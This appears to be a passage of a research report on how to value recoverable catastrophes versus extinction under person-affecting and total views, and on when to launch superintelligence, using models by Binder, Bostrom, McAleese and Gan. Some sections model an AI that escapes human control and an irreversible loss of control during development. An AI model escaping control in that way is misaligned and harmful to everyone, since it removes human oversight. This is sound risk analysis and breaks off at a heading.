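Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction that most people would consider the first difference, between peace and the 99% war, to be greater. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", did not specify the catastrophe, and lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible.

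Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which of the two differences was greater. In the British control group, 213 of 257 people gave that ranking, and only 50 of the 213 thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater.

Four other versions each changed one thing. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them. A third added a short text reminding participants that survivors could recover and go on to a long future. In the fourth, humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated the whole study with an American sample and part of it with Oxford students. The table gives the share of participants with the expected ranking who thought the second difference was greater.

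| Version | British public (1,251) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

All the differences from the control groups were statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the American sample. The percentages for the students are less reliable because about a third of their control group gave a different ranking and did not answer the second question. Schubert and colleagues also recruited 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 86% judged the second difference greater in the control version and 95% in the version with a very good future.

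Parfit's prediction was right in all three general samples, but this is weak evidence that most people hold a person-affecting view. If people cared only about those already alive, a better future for later generations should not have changed their answers so much. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. Even so, half of the British participants still thought the first difference was greater after the reminder. Some of them may hold a person-affecting view, and others may not expect the future to be especially good. In a separate American sample of 183 people, the average participant expected it to be only about as good as the present.

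The original team ran both repetitions. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) again asked the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad, but did not repeat Parfit's comparison. Between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample said it would be, compared with 78% in the earlier American sample. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die, though only the last fits comfortably with the present-generation view.

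A 2022 study by Caviola and colleagues asked more directly about adding people. According to *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, it found that people think adding a happy person is good, by as much as adding an equally unhappy person is bad. The evaluator, Stijn Bruers, was only weakly confident in this finding because he expects such judgements to vary with the other options available.

### If living people might live for centuries

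The figure of 40 lost years per person is based on people continuing to die at the usual ages. In the fourth section of his 2003 paper, Bostrom asks what follows if they might not. He first considers the ordinary case, in which no one now alive survives to benefit from the settlement of space. He puts the loss from extinction in that case "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian should then regard existential risk as very important but not overriding, and should choose what to work on by where she can do the most good.

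He then considers a breakthrough in life extension, or a sudden acceleration in technology, within the lifetimes of people now alive. He thinks nobody should put the chance of this below about 1%, because technology forecasts have such a poor record. A 1% chance of an astronomically large benefit may still be astronomically valuable.

The benefit might not be so large, because extra resources do little for people who already have enough. Bill Gates, for example, does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. Bostrom answers that advanced technology might offer new ways to turn resources into welfare, such as greater mental capacities and much longer lives, and that the value of these need not fall off sharply.

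If it does not, living people have far more to lose from extinction than 40 years each. But they also lose nearly all of it if they die of old age before the technology arrives. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to balance safety against speed, because she places no value on humanity reaching the stars after everyone now alive has died.

By the same reasoning, the survivors of a recoverable catastrophe lose a great deal from a setback. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) models when to launch superintelligence, but its figures can also be used to estimate this loss. Bostrom assumes that people have about 40 years left to live without superintelligence, which is the difference between global life expectancy, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30, rounded for simplicity. After superintelligence, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at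 that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of roughly 1,400 more years.

This report's calculation combines Bostrom's two lifespans with the assumed numbers of the reference case. It assumes that, without the catastrophe, everyone alive would soon receive the treatment and live another 1,400 years. Each of the 4 billion dead therefore loses 1,400 years, or 5.6 trillion in all. The 4 billion survivors live another 40 years on average, and almost all of them die before the treatment arrives, a century late. They lose 1,360 years each, or 5.44 trillion in all. The total loss is 11.04 trillion years, against 11.2 trillion for extinction. For people now alive, the catastrophe is about 99% as bad as extinction, even though half of them survive it.

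That figure assumes that the treatment was certain to come in time. If p is the chance that it would have done, each person can expect 40 + 1,360p more years without the catastrophe. Extinction takes all of these years from everyone, whereas the catastrophe leaves half the population with 40 years each. So:

**Loss as a share of extinction = 1 − 20 / (40 + 1,360p)**

The share is one half when p is zero, as before. It rises to 63% when p is 1%, Bostrom's minimum, then to 75% at 3%, 89% at 10%, and 97% at 50%.

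The share falls if later years of life are worth less than earlier ones. If treatment is certain but the whole 1,400 years is worth only 80 ordinary years, the catastrophe is three-quarters as bad as extinction. The share would also be lower if only some people could get the treatment.

The length of the setback matters too, but only up to the length of a human life. Suppose the survivors' remaining years are spread evenly between 0 and 80 and the treatment was about to arrive. With a 20-year setback, a quarter of the survivors would die before receiving it, losing about 1.4 trillion years of life. The whole catastrophe would then be about 62% as bad as extinction. Once the setback exceeds 80 years, making it longer does almost no further harm to people alive now, because they will all be dead by then. It therefore makes almost no difference to them whether civilisation recovers after a century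 or never does.

### The case for ignoring extra people

Beckstead traces the main argument for person-affecting views to the philosopher Jan Narveson. Its first premise is that if one outcome is better than another, it must be better for someone. Its second is that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, because if she had never existed, she would not have been there to be worse off. It follows that adding a happy person, with no effect on anyone else, does not make the outcome better.

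The argument leads to a conclusion that hardly anyone can accept. In another of Parfit's examples, a woman knows that any child she has will live for only a few years, in pain that nobody can fully relieve. By the second premise, never existing would not have been better for the child. If the birth affects nobody else, the first premise then implies that having the child makes nothing worse. To avoid this conclusion, many people drawn to person-affecting views prefer an asymmetric one.

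An asymmetric view needs some other justification. Melinda Roberts appeals to victims, arguing that a suffering child who exists can complain about her life, but nobody exists to complain if parents decide against having a happy child. Beckstead replies that a happy child who exists likewise has something to be glad about, while a suffering child who never exists has gained nothing. He sees no theoretical reason to count victims and ignore beneficiaries.

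Johann Frick defends the asymmetry by comparing a person's welfare to a promise. Someone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make promises just to increase the number of kept ones. Likewise, parents have a reason to ensure that any child they have fares well, but this gives them no reason to have a child. The comparison supplies the explanation Beckstead asks for, since it is wrong to break a promise but not to refrain from making one. But it will not persuade someone who thinks a happy life is good in itself and not just the fulfilment of an obligation.

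### Extinction as a test case

Beckstead thinks strict asymmetric views do worst when applied to extinction. In one case, everyone freely decides to have no more children, which makes all of them slightly better off. On these views, nothing of value is lost when the last person dies. In another case, humanity can either die out or have a future in which nearly everyone has an excellent life but a very few have a painful disease that makes life not worth living. On these views, extinction is better because only the bad lives count.

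The numbers in the reference case make this objection stronger. A population of 8 billion that lasted for a billion years would live 8 × 10¹⁸ years, while sudden extinction would take 320 billion years of life from people now alive. If more than one future year in 25 million belonged to a life as bad as ordinary lives are good, extinction would prevent more misery than the happiness it destroyed. The chance of no recovery would then also count as a benefit. If no recovery meant that the survivors died out, a 1% chance of it would outweigh all 4 billion deaths once more than one future year in 500,000 was that bad.

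Thomas offers a way to keep the asymmetry without this result. He borrows the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an action and reasons that only justify it. The happiness of future people might never require anyone to create them, but it could still justify creating them along with a few people whose lives go badly. Humanity would then be permitted, but not obliged, to continue.

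Thomas also works out a full theory of the wide, hard kind. To compare two outcomes, one adds up the effects on people who exist in both, then compares the welfare of the other people, but only for as many of them as exist in the smaller outcome. Any excess people in the larger outcome matter only if their lives would be bad. Thomas shows that, given three general principles, the verdicts in cases without risk determine those in risky cases. For this theory, one simply replaces the numbers of people and their total welfare with expected values.

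Thomas's theory uses expected values, which answers one of Beckstead's other objections. He imagines a mother who can give her future child either a 99.99% chance of a flourishing life and a 0.01% chance of one not worth living, or a certain neutral life. On a strict asymmetric view, the first option can only do harm, so she should choose the neutral life. On Thomas's theory, she should take the small risk, because a child exists either way and the first option has far higher expected welfare.

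Thomas's theory does not solve the problem of voluntary extinction. In this case, having no more children makes everyone slightly better off, so continuing the species would make existing people worse off in order to create extra ones. Hard views therefore imply that humanity ought to die out, while soft views imply that either choice is permissible. A reader who thinks it would be a terrible loss if humanity chose to end has a good reason to reject both. Thomas also limits this version of the theory to choices between two options, because "ought to choose" may not be transitive. If one ought to choose A over B and B over C, it may not follow that one ought to choose A over C.

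### Whether the long-term future still matters

Even if person-affecting views can survive these objections, they may not support ignoring the distant future. Greaves and William MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that the distant future matters overwhelmingly on a wide range of moral views. Mogensen argues in *What does the future ask of us?* that it can matter overwhelmingly even if adding a happy person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. According to Thomas, many asymmetric views would require people alive today to make sacrifices to reduce the number and severity of bad lives in the future.

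On a wide view, the residual loss can matter far more than the deaths. If a rebuilt civilisation of 8 billion people lasts for a billion years but the average life is 1% worse than it would have been, the loss is equivalent to 80 million billion ordinary years of life. That is half a million times the loss from the 4 billion deaths. Non-identity removes this loss only on a narrow view, and only if the lives are still worth living.

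In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson considers the view that we should reject longtermism on moral grounds even if we had promising ways to benefit vast numbers of future people. He proves several results showing that this view has severe theoretical drawbacks, which he suspects are worse than those of accepting longtermism. He thinks critics of longtermism would do better to argue that we can't do much to help the distant future.

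Beckstead also considers moderate views, on which extra people count, but for less than others. These avoid the worst conclusions about extinction, because even a low weight adds up over so many people. But in the medical programmes case, a low weight would mean preferring to treat women who are already pregnant even if advice about when to conceive would prevent twice as many disabilities. Beckstead finds this so hard to believe that he thinks the weight must be at least a half.

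A far smaller weight on extra people would be enough to change how bad the reference catastrophe is. If humanity would otherwise number 8 billion for a billion years, an extra person has to count for only more than two-millionths as much as an existing one for the 1% chance of no recovery to outweigh the 160 billion years of life lost by those killed. If everyone now alive would otherwise have lived for 1,400 years, the loss to existing people is about 70 times as large, and the weight has to exceed about one in 7,000.

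## When to build advanced AI if only the long-term future counts

Someone who gives full weight to people not yet born has to decide how long to keep making superintelligence safer before building it, while wars, pandemics and other disasters remain possible. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom explains in an opening note that he had also planned to analyse the choice from the standpoint of existential risk, but set that aside because the paper was already long. He cites Damon Binder's 2021 minimal model for that standpoint.

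### Binder's rule

The model weighs the danger of waiting against the danger of launching. If the background hazard is a constant h per year, humanity survives a wait of t years with probability e^(−ht). The chance that a launch fails starts at p₀ and shrinks by a fraction r each year as safety research advances, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). Binder assumes that a failed launch destroys the whole future, while a successful one secures it and ends the background hazard. So:

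**Chance of a good future = e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))**

Let p be the failure risk at the moment of decision. Waiting another year raises the chance of a successful launch by about r × p. It also costs about h × (1 − p), because a disaster during that year makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger than the cost. They are equal, and the product above is at its maximum, when:

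**p = h / (h + r)**

Humanity should launch once the failure risk has fallen to this level, which takes ln(p₀/p) / r years. The starting risk affects the length of the wait but not the threshold. If the starting risk is already below the threshold, humanity should launch at once.

In Binder's first example, safety research cuts the failure risk by 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, so the threshold for launching is a failure risk of about 1%. In his second example, a government under threat of nuclear war judges the hazard by its own survival and puts it at about 1% a year, so it should be willing to launch at a failure risk of about 9%. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept a failure risk of a few per cent.

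He also points out that if the background hazard never falls to zero, humanity should eventually launch superintelligence, however dangerous that is. A constant hazard makes eventual extinction certain, so any chance of escaping it is better than none. At a hazard of 0.01% a year, humanity could expect to last 10,000 years without superintelligence, but a 1% chance of a billion-year future is worth 10 million years in expectation. The argument fails if humanity could remove the hazard another way, such as by disarming.

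### Which dangers belong in the hazard

Binder's two examples differ by a factor of ten in the hazard because they concern different losses. A nuclear war could end a government for good, but humanity would probably survive it. The e^(−ht) in the formula treats every event it covers as absorbing, so on the total view h may include a recoverable catastrophe only to the extent that it causes a permanent loss. If catastrophes that leave survivors happen at rate b per year, then:

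**h = b × [q + (1 − q) × s]**

The term in brackets is the expected share of the future's value that one catastrophe destroys, made up of q for permanent collapse plus the residual loss s if civilisation recovers. Multiplying it by b gives the expected loss per year of waiting. If several catastrophes strike during a long wait, each leaves on average the same fraction of the value that remained before it, so the future's expected value still shrinks at the rate h.

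The formula leaves out the deaths and the setback because they are too small to matter on this view. Each year of waiting uses up only a billionth of a billion-year future. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a one-point reduction in existential risk would justify more than 10 million years of delay, but steady proportional progress would leave almost no risk to remove long before then. With a starting risk of 20%, r at 10% and no background hazard, the time lost would be enough reason to launch after about 170 years.

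A failed launch might not destroy all of the future's value either. If an AI that escaped human control built a civilisation worth half as much as ours, a failure would lose only half of that value, and humanity should be willing to launch at twice the risk.

Binder uses his government example to warn that publishing a safety technique could increase existential risk, by making a launch safe enough for a threatened government but not for humanity. But publishing does harm only if, without the technique, something would have stopped the government while it waited to launch. Suppose the technique cuts the failure risk from 12% to 5%, so the government launches at once. Without it, the government would have waited about three years and launched at a 9% risk, which is worse for everyone.

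### The reference case

This report's own calculations below apply Binder's rule to the reference catastrophe, which has a 1% chance of occurring each year and a 1% chance of no recovery if it does. They assume that a launch today would have a 20% chance of failing and that safety research cuts this risk by 10% a year.

| How the catastrophe counts | Background hazard | Failure risk at launch | Wait |
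|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly, as always absorbing | 1% a year | 9% | 8 years |
| q = 1%, s = 0 | 0.01% a year | 0.1% | 53 years |
| q = 1%, s = 5% | 0.06% a year | 0.6% | 35 years |

Treating every catastrophe as unrecoverable would move the launch from 53 years away to 8 and make it about 90 times as dangerous. If s is zero, launching after 8 years secures 91% of the future's expected value, compared with 99.4% after 53 years. The mistake therefore loses more than eight percentage points, as much as eight reference catastrophes would destroy.

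Recoverable dangers, even frequent and terrible ones, therefore give people who hold the total view little reason to hurry. Over a 53-year wait, the chance of at least one catastrophe that kills 4 billion people is about 41%. There are 1.8 billion expected deaths in the last 45 of those years alone, which people who hold the total view accept because the loss is so small compared with the value of the whole future.

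The length of the wait is uncertain because q and s are uncertain. Each doubling of the hazard brings the launch forward by about seven years. If s is zero, the wait would be 37 years with a q of 5% and 99 years with a q of 0.01%. If a rebuilt civilisation would have sufficiently better prospects than ours (an s below about −1%), the hazard would be negative, and in this model humanity would never have a reason to stop waiting.

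Mistaking an absorbing danger for a recoverable one is worse than the reverse. If every catastrophe were absorbing, a 53-year wait would leave only a 59% chance of a good future, compared with 84% after 8 years. Even a small chance of this therefore shortens the best wait considerably. Someone who is 95% sure that q is 1%, but thinks there is a 5% chance that nobody ever recovers from such a catastrophe, should wait about 38 years instead of 53.

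### How safety improves during the wait

The long waits in the table also depend on research removing a tenth of the remaining risk every year, even when little is left. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, instead guesses that each year of research would lower the risk by one percentage point. He puts the chance that a superintelligence created in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe at 50%, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. Delay then reduces total risk as long as the other existential risks add less than about 1% a year. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001% a year, so if they were the only other danger, a year's delay would remove 10,000 times as much risk as it added.

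If research lowers the failure risk by a steady one percentage point a year, it hardly matters whether the reference catastrophe is absorbing. Even at a hazard of 1% a year, humanity should wait the full 50 years, because the last year of research removes as much risk as the first. The distinction between recoverable and absorbing dangers affects the launch date so strongly in the table only because, under proportional progress, each year of research removes less risk than the year before. At a failure risk of 1%, another year removes only 0.1 percentage points, so whether that year is worthwhile depends on the size of the background hazard.

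McAleese bases his straight-line estimate of progress on several influences. Researchers solve the easiest problems first, which would slow progress over time. But the number of researchers is growing, and their work becomes more relevant as the systems they study come to resemble the one that will matter. He adds that progress is linear on average even if it is uneven. This average doesn't help in deciding when to stop, because that decision depends on what the next year would achieve, which could be very different from the average over fifty years.

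Bostrom observes that an earlier launch is favoured both when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. On the total view, however, waiting is justified unless progress is extremely slow. With a hazard of 0.01% and a starting risk of 20%, humanity should launch immediately only if research removes less than 0.04% of the remaining risk per year. If it removes 1% a year, the best wait is about 300 years. Three reference catastrophes would be likely in that time, which makes the figure unsuitable as a plan.

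A pause that yields no safety progress only adds exposure to risk, but in the reference case a wasted decade reduces the future's expected value by only about 0.1%. A ten-year pause would make up for that loss if it lowered the risk of failure from 20% to 19.9%. Supporting delay therefore requires only modest confidence that the time would be useful, provided that the pause does not itself make the launch more dangerous.

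A pause might raise the failure risk in several ways that Bostrom lists. Developers could move their work underground or to less scrupulous countries. A national security exemption could shift it into military projects with less oversight and perhaps less competent safety research. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, its end could bring a sudden and riskier jump in AI capabilities. If the failure risk did rise during the wait, waiting would not be justified, however low the background hazard.

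It is also possible to launch too early. Binder notes that his condition compares only neighbouring dates, so a launch date can be better than those just before and after it but worse than a much later one. Suppose research achieves nothing for twenty years and then begins to cut the risk of failure by 10% a year. During those twenty years, launching immediately is always better than waiting one more year. But at a hazard of 0.01% a year, waiting the full twenty years loses only 0.2% of the future, and the progress that follows could remove nearly all of a 20% failure risk.

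Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes this the central unknown in an extension of Binder's condition to an AI lab that faces danger throughout development instead of at a single launch:

**Value of a month's pause = m × A − w**

Here A is the total hazard still ahead, m is the rate at which a month of safety research shrinks it, and w is the hazard of living with the current AI system for that month. The first term is the benefit of learning, and the second is the risk from exposure. If m is zero, only the second term remains.

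Gan's main scenario covers the 18 months in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. The chance of catastrophe is 75% if development continues at full speed and 40% if it pauses for 12 months at the start. Both percentages are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to reproduce them, so the difference is not evidence that pauses work.

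### Dangers from AI before launch

Binder's examples assume a constant background hazard, but AI may raise it before anyone launches a superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make new biological weapons, enable vast swarms of autonomous drones, undermine political institutions or increase international tension enough to start a major war. He concludes that such a rise in the hazard would be a reason to keep the final wait short.

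On the total view, this depends on whether the new dangers are absorbing. If AI added a 1% yearly chance of extinction, the threshold for launching would again be about 9%, reached after roughly 8 years. If AI instead made the reference catastrophe ten times as frequent, with q still at 1% and s at zero, the threshold would be 1% and the wait 30 years. But with a 10% yearly chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one for 30 years is only 5%, so the research the plan relies on would almost certainly be interrupted.

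The catastrophe Gan considers is an irreversible loss of human control. Part of the risk comes from having a capable system in use at all, so it continues during a pause. This part is about 0.2% a month at the start of the scenario, but it rises steeply with capability. If safety research continues at its usual share of computing power, the value of pausing for another month turns negative just before month 16 of the 18. By then the existing system is so dangerous, and so little development remains, that pausing does more harm than continuing.

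This result suggests pausing early, though there is also a case for pausing late. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system, and Gan finds that this favors a later pause if early knowledge also goes out of date. When research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of what researchers learn at the start loses its value, it is best to begin a year's pause after about nine months. Otherwise it is best to begin at or near the start.

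In Gan's model, a pause can sometimes lower the risk even if nobody learns anything during it. Computing power keeps growing while the lab waits, so the lab moves through the later, more dangerous stages faster when it resumes. Without any learning, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points, while a permanent limit on research raises it by about 5 because the lab spends longer at every stage. The benefit of the pause depends on the assumption that fast progress is no more dangerous per step than slow progress, which people who fear a sudden jump after a pause will doubt.

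### Other threats to the whole future

The reference case includes only one kind of catastrophe, and separate risks of extinction have to be added to h in full. Adding the risk of natural extinction, even at Ord's upper limit of one in 1,000 per century, would shorten the 53-year wait by only about a year.

Human threats could matter much more. In *The precipice*, Ord estimates the existential risk over a century at one in six overall and one in ten from AI. That leaves roughly 7% for everything else, or 0.07% a year. Adding this to the reference case raises the launch threshold to 0.8% and shortens the wait to about 32 years. This addition may count some permanent collapses twice, since Ord's figures already include them. Still, on these numbers, most of the reason to hurry comes from dangers outside the reference case.

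Some of those dangers are also one-off transitions. McAleese mentions synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, which an aligned superintelligence could help humanity handle if it came first. Suppose one of these technologies is due in 20 years. In the reference case with s at zero, a launch just before then would have a 2.7% risk of failure. Launching early to prepare for the new technology would be worthwhile only if that technology carried an absorbing risk of more than about 2.3%.

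Superintelligence might also fail to end the background hazard, contrary to Binder's assumption. Thorstad's argument about persistent risk would then apply, and the future would be much shorter than a billion years. If the hazard continued unchanged and life after launch were no better than before, launching would add a risk and remove none, so there would be no reason to do it. If life afterwards were far better or far more people could live, Binder's threshold would barely change. The reason to launch would then be to reach those better years before a disaster struck, which is a reason for speed even on the total view.

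### A catastrophe that interrupts safety work

Binder's formula assumes that the safety research goes ahead as long as humanity survives. But the reference catastrophe sets technology back a century, and it has a 41% chance of happening at least once in 53 years. Survivors could not launch on the planned date and might have lost much of the research. If the same hazard continued while they rebuilt, the extra century would add about another 1% chance of permanent collapse. This has the same effect as doubling q, which shortens the best wait to 46 years.

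Losing the research itself would destroy little long-term value if the survivors were patient. If they had to start again with a 20% failure risk and then waited another 53 years, their chance of a good future would be 99.4%, compared with at most 99.9% if the research had continued, so the loss would be about half a per cent.

The loss is far greater if the survivors build superintelligence as soon as they can, without repeating the safety research. They would then face the original 20% risk, which makes s about 20%. If humanity expects this, it should launch after about 23 years, when the risk of failure is 2%. Preserving safety research where survivors could find and use it would reduce the pressure to launch early, but only if they were willing to wait.

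## When to build advanced AI if only living people count

On the total view, humanity can spend 53 years making superintelligence safer even while facing the reference catastrophe. Most people alive today would die during that wait. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the source of the lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years used earlier, examines which launch date would be best for people now alive.

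Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, a common comparison that he rejects. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small risk of death each day that adds up. The operation carries a much larger immediate risk, but if it succeeds she gains many years of better health. She could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but she might die before one arrives. Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in a similar position, since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest will die within decades unless medicine advances enormously.

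Ageing is therefore a state risk for each living person. It doesn't threaten humanity's long-term future, so it added nothing to the background hazard on the total view, but it can be the largest part of that hazard when only living people count.

### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Suppose an immediate launch has a probability x of killing everyone. People can then expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years on average, compared with 40 if nobody ever launches. Launching gives them more years as long as the risk is below this limit:

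**Highest acceptable risk = 1 − 40 / 1,400 = 97%**

The limit is this high almost entirely because of life extension. Bostrom also considers a successful launch that adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing proves hard to treat. The limit then falls to 33%, or to 67% if life after the launch is also twice as good.

Preventing catastrophes alone would justify much less risk. The reference catastrophe kills an average of 0.5% of people a year. Adding this to Bostrom's ordinary death rate shortens the average remaining life from 40 years to about 33. If superintelligence prevented the catastrophe but did nothing about ageing, the highest acceptable risk would be 17%.

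Some readers doubted that everyone would receive the treatment. If only one person in ten did, the average remaining life after a successful launch would be 176 years and the limit would be 77%. But this average doesn't show that the other nine in ten would bear the full risk and gain nothing.

### Choosing a date

If safety research can reduce the risk, a later launch may be better than either extreme. Bostrom gives everyone a constant yearly risk of death, m₀, of 1/40 or 2.5% before the launch, and m₁, of 1/1,400 or about 0.07%, after a successful one. The chance of failure starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r. If the launch comes after t years, people now alive can expect this many more years on average:

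**E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁**

The first term is the time people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance of a successful launch and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is greatest when:

**t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]**

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. Equivalently, humanity should launch once the failure risk falls to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). Apart from the small m₁, this is Binder's rule with a person's yearly chance of dying as the hazard. People with the two moral views can therefore agree about the AI and the safety research but still choose very different launch dates, because one hazard is 2.5% a year and the other is 0.01%.

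The reference-case calculations in this section are this report's own. With a starting risk of 20% and r at 10%, the launch threshold is a failure risk of 19.4%, which research would reach in about 0.3 years (roughly 4 months). Bostrom's table shows 8.1 months for what looks like the same case, because he takes 10% as the share of the risk removed each year, which makes r about 10.5%.

The catastrophe kills an additional 0.5% of people a year, which raises the hazard to 3% and the threshold to about 23%. The starting risk is already below that threshold, so launching immediately is best for living people.

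One reader called 1,400 years arbitrary and suggested that a million or a billion would make it best to launch immediately in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary and said he chose it to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. A larger number would barely change the launch date. Even if people lived forever after a successful launch, the threshold would rise only from 19.4% to 20%, and someone facing a starting risk of 50% should still wait about nine years.

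### How many people die during the wait

The constant death rate of 2.5% has a much larger effect. At that rate, 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die in the first year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. Both rates are compatible with an average of 40 years left to live, because real death rates are low for most people and rise steeply in old age. A constant rate moves many of those later deaths into the next few years, which strengthens the case against a short delay.

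Using a death rate of 0.8% instead lowers the launch threshold to about 7% and lengthens the wait from 0.3 years to about 11. This is a rough estimate because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. If it had risen to 1% by the time of the decision, the best wait would be about nine years. Critics of the paper do not seem to have made this point, though one complained that the paper takes the standpoint of someone over 60 with cancer and no family.

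Adding the catastrophe's deaths to the actual rate shortens the wait to about 6 years. If survivors would otherwise be certain to get the treatment, the century-long setback is almost as bad for them as death. Counting that loss too shortens the wait to about 3 years.

| Whose loss counts, and which dangers | Background hazard | Failure risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people, Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% a year | 19% | 0.3 years |
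| The same, with catastrophe deaths | 3% | 20% | None |
| Living people, actual death rate | 0.8% | 7% | 11 years |
| The same, with catastrophe deaths | 1.3% | 11% | 6 years |
| The same, with deaths and setback | 1.8% | 15% | 3 years |
| Total view, q = 1%, s = 0 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 years |

A recoverable catastrophe is thus a strong reason for haste on the present-generation view but a weak one on the total view. Choosing either view's preferred launch date also sacrifices much of what the other view values. On Bostrom's figures for ordinary deaths, launching today gives living people an average of about 1,120 more years of life, compared with about 400 if humanity waits 53 years. On the total view, waiting secures 99.4% of the future's expected value, while launching today secures only 80%.

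Correcting the death rate doesn't change Bostrom's general finding, since an 11-year delay is still modest compared with 53 years. But it undermines the more striking claim that someone who faces a 20% risk of extinction, and can reduce it by a tenth each year, should wait only a few months.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom adds three complications, and each can change the answer considerably. The table introduces them one at a time. Its limits for choosing between building AI now and never building it follow from his formulas. Its waiting times come from his tables for a 20% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year. All of these figures use his 2.5% death rate.

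| Assumption added | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 8.1 months |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 72% | None |
| Aversion to risk | 61% | 1.1 years |

With a pure time preference of 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 ordinary years now, while an expected 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much, so discounting reduces the acceptable risk by more than half.

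Better lives after the launch make success more valuable, but there is a limit to the risk they can justify. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, someone who discounts at 3% should not launch immediately at a risk above about 34%, however good those lives would be. Above that level, waiting a year would raise the chance of a successful launch by more than it raised the chance of dying first.

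A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch, depending on how much better life is afterwards. At a starting risk of 50%, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life is no better after launch. If life is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

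The last row allows for the possibility that an extra decade matters less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once. He represents this with a standard utility function in which the value of x years is proportional to x^0.74, an exponent within the range that health economists have estimated. Those estimates come from choices about ordinary lifespans, so they are weak evidence of how people would value their thousandth year.

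### Pausing once the system exists

So far Bostrom has assumed that superintelligence is ready to launch and that safety research proceeds steadily. He next divides the time before launch into a period when nobody can yet build the system and a period when developers have it but hold it back. The second period begins with a burst of safety progress, partly because researchers can use the system itself in their work.

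In his scenarios, this burst cuts risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year. Risk then falls at 5% or 10% a year for five years, and at 2% a year after that. In one scenario, the system is ten years away and research removes 10% of the risk each year until then. The best pause once the system exists is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 80% or more. Many of the best pauses are exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years because research slows down at those points.

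If decision-makers could also speed up the first period, their best option in the same scenario would be to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 8.7 years earlier than otherwise. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The result depends on guesses about how quickly research would move at each stage, and it assumes that whoever has the system can hold it back. A leading developer could use part of its lead over competitors to pause. Bostrom considers this relatively attractive because the pause ends naturally when a competitor catches up, but he notes that leads currently last only months. A developer whose rival is three months behind would therefore get little use from a burst of progress that lasts 1.3 years.

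He also models the case where nobody knows the starting risk, which may be any of seven equally likely values from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time they have reduced its risk by another 20%. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time, so one pass reveals little, but repeated failures clearly suggest that the risk is high.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait. In one scenario where the system already exists, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, with faster progress after the initial burst, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off in both cases, provided decision-makers act on the test results.

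### People of different ages

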